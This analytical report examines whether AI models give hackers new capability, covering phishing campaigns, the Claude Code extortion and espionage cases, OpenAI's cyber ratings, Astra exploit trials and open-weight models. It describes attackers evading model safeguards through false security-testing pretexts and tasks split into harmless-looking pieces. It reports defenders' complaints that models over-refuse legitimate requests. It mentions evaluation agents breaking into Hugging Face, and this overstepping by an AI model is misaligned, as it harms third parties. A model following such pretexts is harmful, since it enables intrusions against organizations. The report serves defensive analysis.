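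Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Aligned UTA0388 Uses AI Tools in Global Phishing Campaigns* reports that between June and August 2025, UTA0388 wrote to organizations in North America, Asia and Europe, posing as senior researchers from invented institutions. At first it sent simple phishing links, but later it held long conversations with its targets before sending a malicious file. Volexity found five versions of the malware, and the later ones hid their communications better.

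Volexity thought the group had used language models for the emails and probably for some of the malware. No single clue proved this, but the campaign was strangely incoherent. Some messages mixed English, Mandarin and German, and the malicious archives contained pornographic videos, nonsense text and Buddhist chants. Volexity considered this more typical of "context-unaware automation" than of a person paying attention.

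These findings fit OpenAI's claim that the group gained nothing novel, but they fit less well with its view that the group benefited from better language and fewer errors. OpenAI saw users polish their drafts, while Volexity found that some of the messages the group sent made little sense. The group may have used another model or an automated system for the worst emails, since its members had been looking into automation with DeepSeek. Neither company established which model wrote which message.

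The group sent up to 26 emails in three days, or about nine a day. One person could manage that, so the figure does not show a large gain in productivity. Volexity lacked the data to say whether the use of AI had succeeded, but it expected the volume of tailored messages, even with some in the wrong language, to create a significant number of chances to break in.

### Anthropic's extortion and malware cases

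In August 2025, Anthropic reported a case in which a model had helped a criminal much more. The criminal had used Claude Code, a programming agent that can run commands and act on the results, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services.

The criminal gave Claude Code written instructions and a cover story about authorized security testing. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses, helped collect passwords and move through networks, and chose which data to take. It then analyzed the victims' finances to set the ransoms and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal demanded $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and Anthropic said some demands were higher. Anthropic believed that one operator could now have the impact of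 a whole criminal team. It did not report whether any victims paid.

In another case, a seller in the United Kingdom offered ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay, for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought the seller could not have written the encryption or the features for avoiding detection without Claude. Other criminals already knew how to do both, so the product may have added little to what criminals as a whole could do, but Claude would still have given this seller a lot of new capability. OpenAI's comparison with public resources can miss such a gain, because a published technique is useful only to someone with the skill to apply it.

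A third case is closer to how hackers used ChatGPT. For nine months, a Chinese threat actor used Claude as an adviser and programmer while attacking Vietnamese infrastructure. The actor appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic did not show that the break-ins depended on Claude, but the case is a reason not to assume that a model has little effect when hackers use it mainly for advice and code.

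Companies also disagree on what counts as novel. Anthropic used the word for the British seller's malware. Google listed malware "with novel AI capabilities" that it had detected in 2025. One program on the list steals login tokens, then uses AI tools already installed on the victim's computer to look for other secrets. Criminals have long stolen secrets from infected computers, but using a model to search for them is newer. The capability is therefore novel only if the word refers to the method rather than the result.

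### The espionage campaign run through Claude

Anthropic made the largest claim about a model's contribution in November. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

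The hackers chose the targets and built a system that split each attack into small technical tasks. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defenses. Claude then mapped networks, found and tested flaws, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. People reviewed the results and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

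Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and said in its announcement that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The company based the percentage on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but did not define a unit of work. The percentage is therefore better evidence of how active Claude was than of how much of the difficult work it did.

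In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people had done the hardest part, building the system. He also estimated that without AI the campaign would have needed a team of about ten. That is close to an estimate of uplift, but it is one company's judgment rather than a measured comparison. Claude also slowed the hackers down by reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret.

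Several researchers thought that Anthropic had oversold the case. In heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could get models to do "what nobody else can do". Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators and said that existing defenses could already detect the techniques. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without indicators, other organizations could not check whether the same hackers had attacked them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately.

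Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she noted that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which the hackers could have done with standard tools. OpenAI's reports also lack this comparison, although Anthropic drew a far more alarming conclusion. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could build its own. She suspected that the hackers wanted attention. If so, the case provides little evidence about groups that prefer to stay hidden.

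*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports Beaumont's other objection, that the hackers "aren't inventing something new". OpenAI and Anthropic largely agree with him. Anthropic wrote that the hackers' custom software focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities", and that the hackers relied overwhelmingly on free, widely available tools. Anthropic thought the campaign mattered because a few people could use those tools against many targets at once.

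Anthropic's cases therefore do not contradict what OpenAI wrote about novelty. They also involve a different company's models, and hackers in the extortion and espionage campaigns used those models to carry out intrusions, which none of OpenAI's fourteen cases describes. But Anthropic's cases are evidence that a model can help hackers substantially without giving them anything novel. Anthropic thought that hackers were probably using other leading models in similar ways, though it could see only how Claude was used. Laboratory research gives this some support. Earlier in 2025, according to CyberScoop, researchers at New York University had used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack.

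## Does the claim still hold for the models of 2026?

OpenAI's reports don't show whether the claim still holds, because the company appears to have published no hacking case since October 2025 and its models have become far better at hacking since then. OpenAI judges that its most capable models can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A hacker with full use of such a model would have an ability that public sources and ordinary tools don't provide.

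### What OpenAI reported in 2026

The 2026 reports cover scams and influence operations. In February, OpenAI described two frauds it traced to Cambodia. One lured Indonesian men to a fake dating service and probably cheated hundreds of people a month. The other posed as law firms that could recover money people had already lost to scammers. The case closest to hacking involved a fake consulting firm whose users asked basic questions about attacking networks. They also drafted emails to American officials, asked where federal buildings were and wanted guidance on face-swapping software. OpenAI thought the emails resembled social engineering but classified the case as "virtual targeting".

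In June, OpenAI reported two influence campaigns from China. One blamed data centers for high electricity prices and the other attacked American tariffs, but few people engaged with either. In August, it disclosed the Cambodian scam operation and a group of Russian accounts. The accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers the Russian and Iranian campaigns. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russians had recruited people in Latin America to work for a fake research center, apparently without telling them who ran it.

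OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a hacking case anywhere else. Its *Security* page lists nine posts from 4 August to 30 September, none with a title about a hacking case. The closest is a post on disrupting a "model-distillation campaign". Distillation copies a model by training another on its answers, rather than breaking into a network.

The lack of new hacking cases in OpenAI's reports does not show that hackers have stopped using ChatGPT, especially as the format of the reports has changed. Earlier reports covered many kinds of cases, but each one since June has had a single theme, so a hacking case might now need its own report. Anthropic also kept finding hackers. Its study of banned accounts covered about five months after OpenAI's last hacking cases, and its 2026 threat report included both suspected state groups and criminals. Since both kinds of hackers were still using Claude,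 it seems unlikely that they had all given up on ChatGPT.

### How OpenAI rates its models

OpenAI rates dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, a policy it first published in December 2023. The definitions of the framework's High and Critical levels both refer to zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

A model is High in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, as TechInformed summarizes them. It can develop working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems, or it can meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into company or industrial networks. A model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

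- find flaws and develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems", without human intervention
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

A hardened system has extra defenses against attack. A model rated High may still need a skilled person to run the operation, whereas one rated Critical could do much of that person's job.

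In December 2025, two months after the last hacking cases in its threat reports, OpenAI announced that it would plan as if each new model could reach the High level. Scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a test system to retrieve hidden text, had risen from 27 percent for GPT-5 to 76 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. In July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the same rating to a whole family of models, including the cheapest.

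OpenAI first warned about the next level, Critical, on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). After several days of tests, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached that level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the threshold.

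| Model | Release in 2026 | Cybersecurity rating | Who got access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | July | High | The general public |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | August | High | Vetted defenders |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | Critical | Selected organizations, then paying users and developers, with limits on advanced security work |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | Critical | Selected customers |

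### The tests behind the Critical rating

The most persuasive evidence comes from two trials described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The targets were a widely used browser and the kernel, or core, of an operating system. OpenAI's own security experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subordinate agents. They watched for safety problems but were not allowed to suggest ideas.

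Astra took 29 hours to break out of the browser's protections and run its own code on the computer. The experts then realized that this version of the browser lacked some of the defenses in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the attack on the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

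Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, an automated test based on 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

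Irregular, a security laboratory that tests AI models, also found a large improvement. In its main test, a model must find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the new model solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it never succeeded against a fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest category.

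That last result casts some doubt on the rating, whose definition requires success against "many" hardened systems. The two organizations may not mean the same thing by "hardened", since OpenAI also used the word for its browser and operating system. The system card describes only those two expert trials in detail, so outsiders can't judge how many systems Astra could break. The evidence that Astra is much better than earlier models is far stronger than the evidence on whether it meets the rating's definition.

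OpenAI then trained a version of Astra for authorized security research and introduced it in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux, the free operating system, and developed working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same setup. GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. According to Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (2026), Irregular thought the new model was broadly comparable to Astra but better on long tasks with many steps.

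In July 2026, agents running OpenAI's models in an evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in is also evidence of the models' capability, though not of misuse by outsiders.

### What stands between these models and a hacker

OpenAI limits who can use its models' hacking abilities. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that Astra went first to a small set of organizations and, within days, to paying ChatGPT customers and developers. Only a small group of testers got its full security capabilities, with wider access to follow through Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier of OpenAI's program for security professionals. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in Daybreak Red, the tier for work that imitates an attacker, and by default their API requests must come from approved networks. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused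 AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) attributes the small release to fears that the model could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands.

These limits also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many had complained about leading models refusing too many legitimate requests. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to cause more friction than it would like.

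For everyone else, OpenAI relies on refusals and monitoring. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but a determined hacker can try more than once. OpenAI also uses automated classifiers to scan for abuse as it happens, and its investigators look for abuse afterwards. For accounts it considers risky, OpenAI makes the model more cautious and examines more of the users' earlier requests.

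The wider view may help against people who split a malicious project into harmless-looking requests, as the Russian-speaking malware developer did in 2025. It may help less against someone who keeps changing accounts, like the ScopeCreep developer, unless OpenAI can connect the accounts.

### Why neither the old cases nor the new scores settle the matter

OpenAI published the last of its fourteen hacking cases before it released any model that it treated as High. The hackers in those cases mostly wanted advice, text and code, and what they got depended partly on what the models could do at the time. OpenAI's finding that they gained nothing novel therefore cannot be assumed to hold for much more capable models. In 2024, for example, SweetSpecter's users asked about ways into a carmaker's systems. An unrestricted version of Astra might be able to search the carmaker's software for a flaw that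 nobody knew about.

For other hackers, the claim may hold as well as it did before. CyberAv3ngers often got into industrial equipment through default passwords, and a model that can break a hardened browser would be little help with that. Many of the phishing groups needed a convincing email more than a new exploit. Better models could still help such groups work on a larger scale, as Anthropic's 2025 cases suggest.

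The test scores don't show that attackers have gained, either. OpenAI's testers gave Astra source code and a laboratory, and they weren't trying to stop it. Some published results reflect the access that approved defenders get, not the version sold to the public. A real attacker has to choose a target, keep servers running, stay unnoticed and turn the break-in into money or intelligence. Irregular's results suggest that staying unnoticed is harder for the model than getting in. On a set of smaller challenges, Astra averaged 100 percent success in finding and exploiting flaws but 52 percent in evading detection.

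Tests can also understate the danger. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, because better tools, further training or more time might bring out abilities that its testers did not see. Cheaper attacks are also worth trying against more targets, and Irregular estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the same price per unit of text.

### The models OpenAI cannot watch

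OpenAI's access limits and monitoring do not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Users can retrain these models to stop refusing requests, and there is no account for the maker to ban. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed models in cybersecurity by six to seven months.

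If that is right, by October a hacker could download a model roughly as good at hacking as the leading closed models of March or April. OpenAI released its first High model in February, so freely available models may well have reached the High level by then. If the gap stays the same, freely available models would match Astra in about March or April 2027. The estimate comes from test results, and a model with a similar score could be weaker at some parts of an attack. Running a large model also takes expensive hardware, though a hacker can rent it.

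OpenAI expects its lead to be temporary. In December 2025, it anticipated that "cyber misuse may be viable from any frontier model in the industry". In a later plan for cyberdefense, it predicted that the most advanced hacking capabilities would not stay with a few American companies for long. When it announced its trusted-access program for defenders, it predicted that many providers would soon offer models capable of cyber work, some of them open-weight.

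OpenAI's investigators have already seen signs of a shift to other models. Users in two of the 2025 hacking cases asked ChatGPT about using DeepSeek. The February 2026 report has a clearer example from an influence operation. A person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The operation's later status reports suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, and described the use of locally run models, especially Chinese ones, in the wider effort. OpenAI knew this only because the same person had used ChatGPT to edit the status reports.

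A more careful operator would have edited them on a local model as well. If hackers switch to local models, OpenAI could find fewer of them even as more of them use AI. Security companies such as Volexity could still find traces of the attacks on victims' computers, but the prompts that show what a model contributed would be on the hackers' own machines.
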